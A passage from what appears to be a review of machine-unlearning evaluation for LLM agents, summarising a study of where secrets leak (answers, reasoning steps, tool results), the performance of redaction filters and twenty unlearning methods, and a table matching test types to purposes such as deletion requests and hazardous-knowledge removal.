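| Database | 83.2% | 85.5% |

For secrets in the weights, the whole increase comes from the summary. The gap somewhat overstates how much the answers leave out, because the agent failed to finish properly on 45 per cent of its runs and often gave no answer to check. For secrets in the text collection, the increase comes from the tool results.

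Yu and colleagues emphasise that TOFU and MUSE detect no leak when the secret is in the prompt, the texts or the database, although the agent leaks it on 22 to 86 per cent of queries. The benchmark results are correct but incomplete, because TOFU and MUSE test only what the weights have learned, and here the weights had not learned the secret. A company that unlearns a customer's record from its model but leaves it in a database should delete it from the database, which is much easier than unlearning it.

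Their results for StaR, a filter that redacts revealing steps from the agent's reasoning, are more worrying. With the secrets in a database, StaR cut leaks in the final answer from 83.2 to 46.3 per cent, but the total stayed at about 86 per cent because the tool results still contained the secrets. With realistic records from another benchmark, LUME, leaks of birth dates in the answer fell from 99.4 to 1.4 per cent, but the total didn't change. A test of the answers alone would have rated StaR almost perfect at protecting those dates. How much this matters depends on who can see the tool results. Some users see only the answer, but some products display the agent's steps, and companies may keep logs.

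Yu and colleagues also applied twenty published unlearning methods to secrets in the weights, using three models. They scored each result with

K-Score = (1 − leakage) × (1 − change on retained people) × (1 − added breakdowns)

Partly revealed secrets count as partial leaks. The second factor falls if the agent becomes more or less likely to reveal facts about the people it should remember, and the third falls if more of its runs fail to finish than before. In one test with the database, ECO, the method that detects forbidden questions, cut leakage from 85.5 per cent to zero, but the share of unfinished runs rose from 9 to 73 per cent, so it scored only 0.345.

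In 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model, the agent broke down on at least half of its runs about either the forgotten or the retained people, and got no score. The set-up may explain this more than unlearning does. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the methods trained the models on plain questions and answers, which can disrupt an agent's format. Even the unmodified Llama agent broke down on about half of its runs. The best method differed for each model: FLAT on Llama (0.763), RMU on Mistral (0.726) and LoKU on Qwen (0.743).

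They conclude that none of the twenty methods demonstrably removes the secret. Their main test only looks for leaks, so it could hardly have shown removal. For example, Llama trained with FLAT, a form of refusal training, revealed no secret word for word in any channel, even when they reworded the question or asked the model to complete a sentence. It gave plausible wrong values instead, as a model that had never learned the facts might. That is a good result for someone who only wants the model not to reveal the secrets, though the model also lost about a quarter of its correct answers about people whose facts it was meant to keep. On Mistral, FLAT broke every run.

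The evidence of leftover knowledge is better for five simpler methods. After another kind of refusal training, the Llama agent leaked very little, mostly because it broke down on 98 per cent of its runs. Given four options, the same model picked the right one 95 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for a model trained only on the retained people.

ECO came closest to reliably withholding answers across channels. It replaces a forgotten person's name with noise before the model processes the question, so the agent can't look the person up. On Mistral, it scored 0.911 for secrets in the weights, higher than the retrained reference's 0.871, even though the secrets were still there. The score can therefore rank withholding an answer above removing the knowledge. Yu and colleagues told ECO exactly which questions to block instead of relying on its classifier, which can make mistakes.

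Another serious flaw in ECO is that it reveals other people's data. When the secrets were in the text collection or the database, most of its replies about forgotten people named someone else and gave that person's true address, occupation or employer. K-Bench counts such a reply as a success, despite the exposure, because it doesn't contain the secret the question asked for. Counting these replies as leaks only when the other person was also on the forget list roughly doubles ECO's leakage, to between 0.11 and 0.16.

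### Matching the tests to the purpose

The right test depends on what someone could still do with the model and on whether the complaint is about the text, the data or a skill.

| Purpose | Non-disclosure | Recovery tests | Derived-capability probes | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding text behind a hosted service | Needed, in every channel that users can see | Rewordings, plus fine-tuning if the service offers it | Not needed | Users can reach the text only through the service |
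| Releasing open weights | Needed, without outside filters | Needed, including fine-tuning and quantisation | Needed only if the developer claims to have removed a skill | Anyone can drop the filters and change the weights |
| Honouring a deletion request | Needed only if the person also wants the content hidden | Needed, against the retrained reference | Needed if the data could have taught a skill | The request concerns the data, and R may still supply the answer |
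| Removing hazardous knowledge | Needed | Needed, especially for open weights | New tasks needed, but with a safe level as the target | The danger is the same whichever documents taught it |
| Removing poisoned data | Not enough | Needed | Needed, measuring what the attacker wanted | The harm is the behaviour, not the poisoned text |
| Removing the benefit of unlicensed data | Needed if the model could copy the text, but not enough | Needed | Needed | The benefit includes skill on new tasks |

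When a model's weights are open, whatever stops it from answering has to be in the model itself. Bogen and colleagues point out that a released model can't include its own system of filters, so everyone who builds on it would have to add them again. ECO's protection would be lost in the same way.

The row on hazardous knowledge does not follow the retraining standard. If ordinary chemistry texts in R teach a model enough to help someone make a weapon, the retrained reference is dangerous too, and matching it would not make the unlearned model safe. But removing all the knowledge that contributes could mean removing school chemistry. Even a perfect score would leave some risk, because the model may supply one harmless-looking detail to a user who already has the rest of the recipe. No test of the model alone can detect this risk, because it also depends on what the user knows.

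Whether a test result shows that a company has met a deletion request depends on what the person asked for. If the model now gives the woman's phone number only because it is on a public page in R, the company has met a request to delete her customer record, but not a request to stop giving out her number.
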